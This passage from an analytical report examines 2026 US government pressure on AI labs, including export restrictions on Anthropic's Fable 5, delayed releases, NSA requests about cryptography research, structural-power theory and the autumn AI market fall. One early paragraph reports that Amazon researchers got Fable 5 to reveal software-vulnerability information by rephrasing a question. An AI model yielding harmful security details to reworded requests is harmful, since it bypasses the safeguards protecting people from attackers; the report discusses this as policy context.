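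The restrictions ended before a court could decide whether using a model counts as exporting it. When a customer asks Claude a question, the customer receives an answer, but the model stays on a server. Commerce's older guidance on cloud computing generally treated remote access to computers as a service rather than an export. Published software is also generally exempt, so the controls are of little use against open-weight models.

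According to media reports collected in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), the restrictions began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found that they could get Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon told the White House. Amazon may have been genuinely alarmed, and some reports suggest that it told Anthropic first. But it also sells competing models, so it had a commercial reason to be less patient than an ordinary shareholder.

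Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would provide the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that can write secure code. Chris Wysopal, who signed it, pointed out that companies used these models to find flaws in their own software, so the order also hurt defenders. He thought the government should have told Anthropic about the problem and let the company fix it.

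The government had some reason to worry, since Anthropic itself had restricted its Mythos model in April over similar concerns. But if GPT-5.5 offered the same information, restricting Anthropic alone did little to keep that information from foreign attackers. The order also looked less like a narrow technical measure after Hegseth cited it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

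Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the restrictions, and Commerce lifted them in late June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* says the suspension lasted nineteen days and argues that its cost can't be isolated from the company's revenue figures. At the second quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue from all its products was about $2.4 billion in nineteen days. The loss must have been much smaller, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to older models.

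### Requests to test, delay or pause

Fable 5 was still offline when the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The June executive order had invited labs to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

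Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). In public he supported extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks and said it should not become the permanent standard.

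OpenAI was legally free to refuse a delay of a few weeks. But two weeks earlier the government had shown that it could get a competitor's newest models taken offline in a day, and OpenAI had filed confidentially for its own stock market listing. Both gave it good reason to accept, especially if it expected to have a say in how the government would handle later models.

The government also makes such requests in secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several of these models. He calls this something like a secret regulatory regime, and considers the government's involvement smart and proactive.

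The NSA's interest became public in December 2026 because of cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and private messages. At least three labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China could steal the results, and that it is unclear whether all the labs paused.

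OpenAI and Anthropic responded in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But they announced no pause and defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

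The labs therefore gave the government much of the secrecy it wanted but apparently conceded less when it wanted them to stop. An informal request lets officials act on a danger too new for any statute to cover. But it gives the lab no published reasons to dispute and no deadline after which it may go ahead. A lab with public shareholders may also need to explain to them a costly delay that officials would rather keep quiet.

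### Why the pressure acts through investors

Newsbeast reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the company's public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its employees. If investors took such threats seriously, the company's market value could fall by far more than it lost in government sales. The comparison below uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, about $68 billion annualised, and its market value of roughly $1.63 trillion on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

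| Loss (illustration) | Size | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| All government contracts for one year, at 1% of revenue | $0.7 billion | The company |
| The same contracts for good, if investors value them like the rest of the business | $16 billion | Shareholders |
| A 5% fall in market value | $82 billion | Shareholders |
| A 5% lower price in the November listing | $4.6 billion | The company |

The 5% fall in market value is five times the $16 billion in the second row, which values a year of government sales at the roughly $24 investors were paying for each dollar of annual revenue. This comparison is fairer than dividing the fall by a year of government sales, which gives about 120, because market value reflects the revenue investors expect in all future years. Government contracts make up at most 1% of revenue, so losing them should lower the company's value by about 1%, unless investors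 also take the loss as a sign of worse to come.

Investors could cause such a fall without further government action. If they saw an extra one-in-twenty chance of a permanent order that made the shares worthless, the shares should lose about 5%. The June restrictions gave them a reason to consider that risk. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, expected Anthropic and the administration to reconcile within 48 hours and then have the same dispute six weeks later.

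A 5% fall in the share price would cost each founder over $1 billion on paper and the employees together more than $11 billion. The company itself loses money only if it is about to sell shares. If it had listed at a price 5% lower, it would have raised $4.6 billion less, which equals nearly seven years of government sales at the current pace. A government therefore has the most leverage over a lab in the months before a large share sale.

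Investors did not react this way in 2026. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had badly hurt Anthropic, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly risen to more than $900 billion since the ban. In June, Jay Ritter, who studies stock listings at the University of Florida, told Barron's that he expected Anthropic to go ahead with its listing. On 18 November, the day the government's lawyers asked the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, Anthropic priced its shares above the expected range. They fell to $73.85 a week later and then rose to $122.18 by 3 December. When prices move this much, a 5% fall in a day is ordinary, and only a much larger or longer fall would force a lab to change its plans.

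Investors may have ignored the dispute because revenue was growing so fast, or because the June restrictions ended before they did much damage. A lab with slower growth and less cash would be easier to pressure. OpenAI had yet to go public when it agreed to delay GPT-5.6, though it may also have shared the government's view of the risk.

### Damaging a supplier the state needs

The Pentagon replaced much of what Anthropic had supplied. By mid-June, Roytburg reports, it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers and would no longer depend on one provider. It said this during a feud with Anthropic, so it had good reason to sound unaffected. Still, three and a half months is fast for a large bureaucracy. The switch was possible because other frontier labs wanted the work. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within a day of Hegseth's February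 order.

Replacing Claude does have drawbacks. Soldiers and analysts can't use it even when it is the best model for a task, and contractors have to search their own software for it. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials supported Anthropic in court, arguing that its position strengthens the American lead in AI.

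Other labs now know that a disagreement over contract terms can end in a designation. Some will accept the Pentagon's terms to avoid one. But a lab that earns less than 1% of its revenue from the government can decide that government work isn't worth the risk, particularly if it would have to build a special version of its model for classified use. The government could then try to compel the lab under the Defense Production Act, but it would face the difficulties described above.

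Export controls could do more harm because they reduce the commercial revenue that pays for the next model. Anthropic could easily absorb nineteen days, but if the government kept its newest models off the market for a year, the company would still owe most of the roughly $70 billion due on its compute commitments that year while its customers moved to competitors. It had enough cash after its listing to survive this, but investors would demand a much better price for funding the next expansion. They would probably also worry about the other American labs, which are subject to the same law. Linthicum expected labs to become more hesitant about releasing new models. Foreign customers might also look for suppliers outside Washington's control, a risk discussed in a later section.

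The government could also lose information. It learned of the weaknesses in cryptography because the labs reported them, and it could hardly have ordered a company to hand over a discovery that officials didn't know about. Anthropic made its report even though the government had banned its products from defence work and was fighting it in court. But the June restrictions also began with a company telling the White House about a dangerous capability. If a lab expects its next report to get its best model taken off the market, it has a reason to keep testing for a few more weeks before telling the government.

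## Does the need for private investment make governments reluctant to regulate AI?

The US government can take a lab's best model offline within days, but it has reasons to leave the industry alone. AI spending creates jobs, and AI shares make up a large part of many people's savings. Political scientists use the term "structural power" for the influence businesses have, even without lobbying, because governments need their investment. If AI investors have much of this power, a government that lets them pay for frontier AI may give up some regulation it would otherwise want.

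### Why governments worry about investors

The idea comes mainly from the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, who set it out in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and in a 1982 essay, "The Market as Prison". Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, explains the argument with the minimum wage. A government could double it overnight, and many voters might approve. But employers would hire fewer people or move their money abroad, and voters would blame the government for the resulting unemployment. Nobody has to organise this punishment. A government can forbid companies to do things but usually can't order them to invest or hire, so it has to make both attractive. Lindblom called the market a prison because politicians who foresee the punishment drop reforms without trying them.

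In a 1977 essay reprinted in *Revising State Theory* (Block 1987), the sociologist Fred Block argued that business leaders don't need to conspire to influence policy. Governments of every ideology depend on a healthy economy because they need tax revenue and the ability to borrow, and they lose public support when unemployment rises. Private companies make most investment decisions, so they can collectively veto a policy by investing less. Each company considers only its own prospects, including whether taxes will rise or officials will interfere. Block called the sum of these judgements business confidence.

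In Block's typical case, a left-wing government wins an election and starts a large reform programme. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the country's currency. The government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange, which frighten domestic companies, so they stop investing. Unemployment rises, goods run short, and the government loses its majority or, as in Chile under Salvador Allende, falls to a coup. Every investor involved can act purely out of financial self-interest. Companies also lobby, but Block considered lobbying less important, calling it "the icing on the cake".

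Business confidence also depends on short-term prospects, so investors may resist a reform that would help them in the long run. An AI safety rule might prevent an accident that would otherwise lead to a much harsher crackdown, but investors would notice the cost of the rule first.

Block thought the veto stopped working in major wars and depressions. In a war, government orders keep factories busy, and companies don't want to look unpatriotic. In a depression, companies already invest so little that a further fall is a weak threat. If his argument holds for AI, governments would be most reluctant to regulate it during a boom and more willing after a crash, at least until investment recovers.

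Some statistical evidence supports the theory. In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank (1992) studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that governments tended to reduce corporate taxes when businesses invested little, especially in economic crises. Swank added qualifications about how strongly taxes responded. Corporate taxes affect companies in every industry, so the finding is weaker evidence about safety rules for a single industry such as AI.

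### Rules in force and rules that investors expect

*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) turned the theory into a mathematical model. In the model, owners divide their profits between new investment and their own consumption. Wage earners want a larger share of national income, and the government sets taxes and transfers. Owners look ahead, so the taxes they expect next year affect what they do today.

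Przeworski and Wallerstein found that a government could choose almost any division of consumption between owners and workers without stopping investment, provided it used the right taxes. One such tax applies only to profit that owners take out for themselves, not to profit they reinvest. This assumes that owners can't avoid the tax by moving abroad.

| Tax on profit the owner takes out | Take it now | Reinvest, take it next year | Gain from waiting |
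|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $120 million | 20% |
| 40% in both years | $60 million | $72 million | 20% |
| None now, 40% next year | $100 million | $72 million | −28% |

The tax that applies in both years costs the owner a lot of money, but her return on investing is still 20%. If she expects the tax to start next year, she does better by taking the $100 million now. Even with only a 42% chance of the tax, reinvesting would bring her about $100 million on average, no more than she could take now.

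Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that the theory is false for policies already in force but may be true for policies that investors expect and that have not yet taken effect. A government that wants to redistribute income may therefore lose investment between announcing the policy and applying it.

Unlike this tax, most AI rules reduce the return on the investment itself. If mandatory testing cut the $120 million to $112 million, this owner would probably still invest, but someone with a less profitable project might not. A safety rule can therefore reduce investment even after everyone is used to it.

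Expectations about regulation matter especially in AI because labs order compute years ahead. If Congress spent two years debating a ban on training runs above a certain size, a lab wouldn't know whether it could use its new data centre to train its next model, and lenders would charge more because of the uncertainty. A moderate rule that passed quickly could frighten investors less than the debate would.

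A president can also reassure investors simply by promising not to regulate. Trump has said his administration would not "allow" any "robust regulation" of AI, according to Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. Such a promise becomes less reassuring as the next election approaches, because a successor can break it.

### When business loses

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Oxford political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared disputes over corporate takeover rules in several rich countries. Managers usually got their way when the public paid little attention, because politicians and journalists relied on their expertise. When voters cared about the issue, politicians had more to gain from opposing managers.

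Culpepper and Raphael Reinke later compared the American and British bank rescues of 2008. The US Treasury made even healthy large banks accept public capital on its terms. In Britain, HSBC could refuse, because it earned most of its money in other countries. The American banks were richer and better connected than most companies, but they could not refuse because they depended on the US market.

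American AI labs are in a similar position. Their data centres, staff and investors are mostly in the United States, and the government controls exports of the chips they would need abroad. Investors can leave much more easily, because a pension fund can sell its AI shares and buy shares in another industry the same day.

Smaller governments have more to lose if a company leaves. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland finds an example of Lindblom's theory in Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a huge factory. A regional government that wants jobs is in a weak bargaining position if the company can build in the next region.

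### How much of the economy depends on AI

In *The Big AI State*, Chen cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. The estimate overstates how much the economy depended on AI, because many of the chips and servers came from abroad and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Without the AI boom, some of the money, workers and electricity it used would have gone to other projects.

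Spending by the biggest technology companies has since grown to roughly $800 billion in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top*. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia University, projects a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032. That averages nearly $1.3 trillion a year, or about 3.6% of the American economy. Electricians and plumbers have earned higher wages, while people who buy phones and laptops pay more because data centres compete for the same chips.

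A fall in share prices can hurt the economy even if companies keep building, because people who feel poorer spend less. AI-linked companies make up nearly half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to a JPMorgan figure quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams. Nvidia alone made up 8% in October 2026.

In November, Nvidia lost $1.5 trillion of market value in less than two weeks. Common Dreams estimated that American households bore about $1.2 trillion of the loss, or $9,200 per household, by extending the economist Justin Wolfers's estimate for the first days of the fall. Most households lost much less than this average, since the richest tenth of families own roughly 85% of all stock wealth. If the richest tenth own the same share of Nvidia stock, they lost an average of about $78,000 per household, and the rest lost an average of about $1,500.

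A president might reasonably worry about both the richest tenth, who do a large share of the country's spending, and the rest, many of whom watch their pension accounts.

In *Becoming a State Project*, Theine and Bettin (2026) go further than Lindblom and argue that states are beginning to adopt "the survival and dominance of specific AI firms as their own objectives". Earlier internet platforms tried to bypass the state, whereas frontier AI companies seek its contracts and patronage. On this view, officials still avoid frightening investors in general, but they now also want particular companies to win.

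Chen documents a good deal of government help for the AI industry. The Trump administration has told agencies to exempt data centre projects from environmental reviews, opened federal land to developers and promoted American AI systems abroad. Investors were already eager, so Chen thinks the purpose is to make their returns more certain.

This evidence shows that the government is committed to the AI industry, but Theine and Bettin's claim that it is committed to "specific" companies is harder to defend. The same government was in a dispute with Anthropic for much of 2026. Theine and Bettin also describe AI companies as losing money on their services with no clear path to profit, which no longer fits Anthropic well, since its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Nvidia is a much better example of a company whose success has become the state's concern.

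### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

The need for private investment appears to make some governments more reluctant to regulate AI, though it is hard to separate from other motives, such as competition with other countries. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, much of it from private and foreign investors, and called for simpler European rules. The same month, the Guardian reported that the British government had delayed its AI bill, partly over concern that regulation could make the country less attractive to AI companies.

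On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back. Five days later they voted unanimously to bring him back, according to the company filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that, in between, Trump telephoned leading figures on Wall Street and in Silicon Valley and mainly heard that the country needed a strong Nvidia. He also worried privately about what a collapse in the company's value would do to the wider economy. Over a weekend, he and Vice President JD Vance spoke repeatedly with Huang and the directors, who wanted to know whether the government considered Huang a security risk. Officials assured them that it did not, that he was not the target of a Justice Department investigation, and that the government had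 no legal issues with him.

When Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's return on 23 November, its shares rose 31%, adding $952 billion to its market value, and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%. But Nvidia's shares remained far below their October high, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The company had lost more than $2.5 trillion in value over six weeks, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang After Trump Pressure Amid China Spy Concerns*. About $1 trillion of that must have been lost before the scandal, so Huang's return could hardly have restored it all.

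Trump gave several reasons for intervening, including that Huang had unique knowledge and might go to work for a Chinese company. He also said the fall in AI shares had helped him make his case to the board. While Huang was testifying in the Senate on 3 December, Trump wrote, "I don't want to be presiding over a Financial Collapse", and vowed not to end up like Herbert Hoover, who was president when the Great Depression began (The American Conservative's *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang*). His statement is a very clear example of the concern Lindblom attributed to politicians.

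The case differs from Lindblom's theory in one respect, because the president pressured a company's directors instead of giving way to them. The Korea Times' *Chips too big to fail* (2026) argues that the administration used a stock market panic to impose its will with no apparent harm to itself. Pentagon officials had even discussed using the Defense Production Act against the board, according to a Washington Post report cited by Horowitz.

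Block's version explains this better because he expected officials, unlike individual companies, to look after investment across the whole economy. Nvidia's directors had to think about their own company's reputation and legal risks, while Trump was thinking about the whole market.

Critics objected first on security grounds. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had prepared a classified memorandum earlier in the year warning about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, and Rubio took no part in the effort to reinstate him. Republican congressman Don Bacon said Huang had been compromised and the board should have ignored the White House. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called the reinstatement "indefensible, irresponsible and incomprehensible".

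Others worried about how companies will behave if a president can overrule their boards. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, said Nvidia's board appeared to be run "out of the hip pocket of the White House" (Boyle, Green and Trentmann, in *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump*). *Jensen Huang's bail-out will not be the AI boom's last*, a column in the Hindustan Times, points out that executives now have a reason to make themselves indispensable. They can do this by running the company well, or possibly by refusing to train a successor.

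The case is relevant here mainly because of export controls, since reinstating a chief executive is not a regulatory decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on a trade blacklist "for months", but that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. Commerce blacklisted it the week Huang returned. The delay began long before Nvidia's shares collapsed, so fear of a market crash can't fully explain it.

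Officials assured Nvidia's board that they had no legal issues with Huang while the FBI and the Justice Department were still examining possible export violations. The government did not give Nvidia immunity, and Trump agreed to say publicly that the company should cooperate. Nvidia also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls. If prosecutors later find wrongdoing, they will have to explain why the president's assurance was wrong.

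### Evidence against the theory

The US government has hurt several AI companies, so fear of AI investors does not always deter it. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip the company had designed for China. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that the restriction cost Nvidia billions and halved its share of the Chinese market. The administration acted while stock markets were still recovering from that month's tariff shock, which suggests that calming investors was not its main concern.

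Trump has also said that he considered breaking up Nvidia. He dropped the idea because he "found out it's not easy in that business" (Mukherjee, 2025, *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*). Aides had told him that new competitors would take years to catch up. In 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's models and banned them from defence work.

A defender of the theory could reply that most of these measures affected one company and left investors free to invest in another. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, OpenAI was ready to take the work. Even the H20 restriction affected sales in China rather than investment in the United States. Structural power should matter most for rules that reduce AI investment everywhere, such as a long pause in training, and less for rules on disclosure or testing, which cost little compared with $800 billion of annual spending.

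This reply also explains why Nvidia received better treatment than Anthropic. Customers can replace one lab's model with another's, but Nvidia had more than 90% of the AI chip market in 2025, so a crisis at the company would have affected nearly every American lab.

Public opinion is another problem for the theory. More Americans think AI is developing too fast than too slowly, and Mint's *The high political cost of Trump's loyalty to Jensen Huang* describes a backlash from voters who fear for their jobs and suspect politicians of making special deals with insiders. If Culpepper is right, this much public attention should weaken the industry. Members of both parties attacked Huang's reinstatement, and the Senate Banking Committee publicly questioned him ten days later.

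But the same voters would probably punish a government for a recession. They may want both slower AI and growing pensions, and might not thank a politician who sacrificed their pensions to slow AI. People see a fall in their savings within days but may never hear about an accident that a safety rule prevented. Public attention therefore helps a government regulate only if voters believe regulation won't cost them much.

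### Telling the explanations apart

Lobbying, officials' own investments and a sincere belief in a race with China could all produce the same light regulation as structural power. These explanations predict different outcomes in some situations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural power | Rules loosen when AI investment or share prices fall, whoever is in office | A government imposes costly rules on the whole industry during a market fall |
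| Lobbying | Companies with access to officials do better than their rivals | Companies that don't lobby get the same treatment |
| Personal financial interest | Policy follows what officials own | A successor with no AI shares makes the same decisions |
| Belief in a race with China | Officials accept losses for American investors if a measure hurts China more | Officials allow sales that help Chinese labs, just to support share prices |

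Lobbying best explains how Nvidia got permission to sell the H20 again. The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance* reports that in the months after the April 2025 restriction, Huang travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted allies in the White House. He then made his case in the Oval Office, and within days the administration reversed its decision. Nvidia had just become the first public company worth more than $4 trillion, so the government had no reason to fear investor panic. A trade deal with China over rare earth magnets, which officials linked to the reversal, may also have contributed.

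Intel's experience in August 2025 suggests that personal appeals can save a chief executive's job even when the stock market is in no danger. Trump had suggested that Lip-Bu Tan, the chipmaker's chief executive, should lose his job because of his ties to Chinese companies. TechSpot's *Satya Nadella, Jensen Huang, and Michael Dell all urged Trump* reports that the heads of Microsoft, Nvidia and Dell appealed to Trump or his aides. Trump then met Tan and began to praise him. Intel was worth a tiny fraction of what Nvidia was, and Tan's departure would not have threatened the market. Trump might therefore have helped Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, a friend and a donor to his White House ballroom, even if Nvidia's shares had held steady. But the falling market more easily explains the speed of the effort and the vice president's involvement.

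Personal financial interest is harder to test. Trump's disclosed Nvidia holdings rose from at most $1.3 million at the end of 2024 to between $12.5 million and $58 million a year later, and he gained up to $15 million on the day of Huang's return. The White House says outside institutions manage his portfolio with computer models that copy stock indexes, and that he can't influence them. Even if so, he could have known that he owned Nvidia shares. He made money from the same rise in share prices that he wanted for the country, so his decision would look the same with either motive.

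Officials believed in a race with China well before the economy depended on AI. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) describes a national commission on AI formed in 2018 under Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. The commission warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade. In 2020, technology companies cited the same threat in Congress to argue against regulation. AI investment was a small part of the economy then, so officials could find the argument convincing without a stock market boom. Some may have learned it from the companies, in which case their belief is both sincere and a result of lobbying.

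People who believe in the race can still disagree about what to do about Nvidia. On the Sunday before Huang's return, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, confirmed that China had obtained top Nvidia chips despite export controls. Someone who wants to keep those chips from China would see that as a reason for caution. Huang argues that the United States wins if the whole world depends on its chips, and that sales abroad bring in tax revenue that pays for the military. Trump seems to share much of this view, so his support for Huang is consistent with a sincere belief in the race.

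Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that the administration made more regulatory concessions in November 2026 as investors sold AI shares. On 12 November, for example, the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Structural power would explain this timing, but officials may well have started drafting the measure before the sell-off. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also report that financial regulators had eased requirements for some data centre debt in the summer. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, before anyone could say that economic growth depended on AI. The administration has favoured light regulation whether markets were rising or falling, which suggests conviction or lobbying at least as much as fear of investors.

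The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 will provide a better test. Their leaders opposed Huang's reinstatement and have no reason to protect Trump's investments. If they also hesitate to pass costly safety rules while AI shares are falling, structural power will be a more convincing explanation. Another possible explanation is that they want the technology industry's donations back, as The American Conservative suspects.

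## What happens to a state's AI capability if investors pull back?

In the autumn of 2026 many investors began to doubt that AI would earn back what companies were spending on it. They kept funding the strongest companies, but they charged weaker ones much more and turned some away. This was a mild withdrawal, since no frontier lab failed and no government lost access to a model, but it showed which companies would run short of money first.

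### The market fall of autumn 2026

Companies that build data centres with borrowed money suffered first. On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main interest rate to between 3.75% and 4%, according to The Business Times' *Why tech, data centre IPOs are facing delays*. Loans became more expensive, and cautious investors could earn more from government bonds. CoreWeave, an indebted cloud company, had sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%. By mid-October buyers wanted about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

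Companies then began to delay or drop plans to sell shares. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) reports that by 22 October Anthropic's was the only listing left on a once busy autumn calendar for technology companies. The data centre companies Switch and Nscale had postponed theirs, and two others, AirTrunk and Firmus, had paused or withdrawn. A month later, The Straits Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans* reports, DayOne, a data centre company in Singapore, put a sale of up to $5 billion on hold. Not all of these delays are evidence that investors doubted AI. Firmus wanted a valuation of $30.6 billion, nearly three times its August valuation, and Nscale also had questions from the securities regulator to answer.

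Anthropic sold its shares at $83. On their first day of trading, 19 November, they reached $115.10 and closed at $97.17 (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). The next day the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.3%. The S&P 500 fell 3.7%, which left it 10% below its recent high (Weinberg, *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*). Anthropic dropped below its offer price on 24 November, but by 3 December its shares had climbed to $122.18. The share price changed direction twice in two weeks, which made it an unreliable measure of the company's funding.

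News broke on 4 December that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target. The Nasdaq fell 2.4% that day to 24,186.78 and the S&P 500 fell 1.5% to 7,297.07, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Shares in Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, fell 9.4% to their lowest close since May 2023.

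Even so, the Nasdaq ended that week 0.2% higher, and the S&P 500 had recovered roughly half of its autumn loss. By comparison, the Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, after the internet boom. In NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*, Joseph Brusuelas, an economist at the consultancy RSM, said the AI bubble was deflating rather than bursting. Share prices support that so far, but the debt market looks worse.

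### What lenders charge

Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. The premiums below come from two German market reports, *KI-Schulden* (2026) and *Oracle Anleihen*.

| Borrower | Yearly cost of insuring $100 of debt | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $0.94 | 20 November |
| Oracle | $3.93 | 4 December |
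| SoftBank | $5.01 | 25 November |
| CoreWeave | $13.14 | 25 November |

A year earlier it cost less than 80 cents to insure $100 of Oracle's debt.

The premiums give a rough probability of default. If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, which is a common assumption, a premium of 13.14% implies a default risk of about 22% a year, or about two in three over five years. The same calculation puts Oracle's five-year risk at a little over one in four. Both figures are probably too high as forecasts, because the sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk. Few people trade these contracts, so a handful of deals can move the price.

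The last week of November was the best for shares since 2022, while default insurance reached record prices, according to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*. A government that wants early warning of trouble with its compute should watch lenders, because they decide whether the most indebted builders can continue.

### How a loss of confidence would reach a state

Higher interest rates reduce the amount of compute a lab can afford, even if nobody cancels a project. Suppose a cloud company borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it in equal yearly instalments over five years. It would pay its lenders about $2.6 billion a year at CoreWeave's June yield, and about $3.2 billion at 17.9%, the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds on 25 November. If the cloud company passes on the full increase, a lab with a fixed budget gets about 18% fewer chips (ignoring electricity and the cloud company's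 own profit).

If investors pull back, some builders can't borrow, and they delay or cancel data centres. Oracle used up about $5.4 billion of cash in its latest quarter and doesn't expect its operations to cover its investment until the second half of 2028. It says it has secured the $20 billion it needs for its OpenAI contract, but analysts at Morgan Stanley are sceptical. If Oracle ran short, OpenAI would get its compute late, even if OpenAI's own finances were healthy. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032. This protects CoreWeave if customers leave, but doesn't pay for the roughly $50 billion a year that analysts expect it to spend on new equipment.

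A lab short of compute will usually serve its paying customers first and train less. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, about 7% to free users and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. If such a lab lost a fifth of its compute and took the whole cut from training, research and internal use, it would have about 30% less compute for them.

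A government might not notice for a long time. The models it already uses would keep running, but the next one would arrive late or be less capable than it could have been. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. If investors had stopped funding new orders in December 2026, the compute shortage would have appeared mostly in 2028, or sooner where a builder failed to deliver what it had already promised.

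A weak lab may look for a buyer before it runs out of money. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which had raised $1.3 billion nine months earlier. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. The researchers kept working on AI in the United States, so the country lost little capability, but the government had one fewer possible supplier. In a wider slump, Microsoft and its peers might cut their own spending and be less interested in hiring a rival's whole team.

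Employees may leave before a lab is sold. Labs pay them largely in shares, so when the shares lose most of their value, an offer from a competitor or a foreign company looks much better. A government can block chip exports fairly easily, but it would struggle to stop employees from moving abroad.

Model weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, are the last things to change hands. A lab in trouble can sell them, or lenders can take them if the lab pledged them as security. Most of the deals described earlier use chips as security instead. In the United States, a government committee can block a foreign purchase that threatens national security, but a foreign government that only rents access to the model cannot block a sale. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) rightly treats market forces, as well as government orders, as a threat to the supply of models.

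If investment falls everywhere, a country's position relative to its rivals might not change. Chinese AI companies also lost investors in 2026. Shares in Z.AI, which had listed in Hong Kong in January, fell more than 85% from their June peak, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*. But a government that uses AI to defend its networks still needs models that can counter current attacks, however much its rivals spend.

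### What a bankruptcy leaves behind

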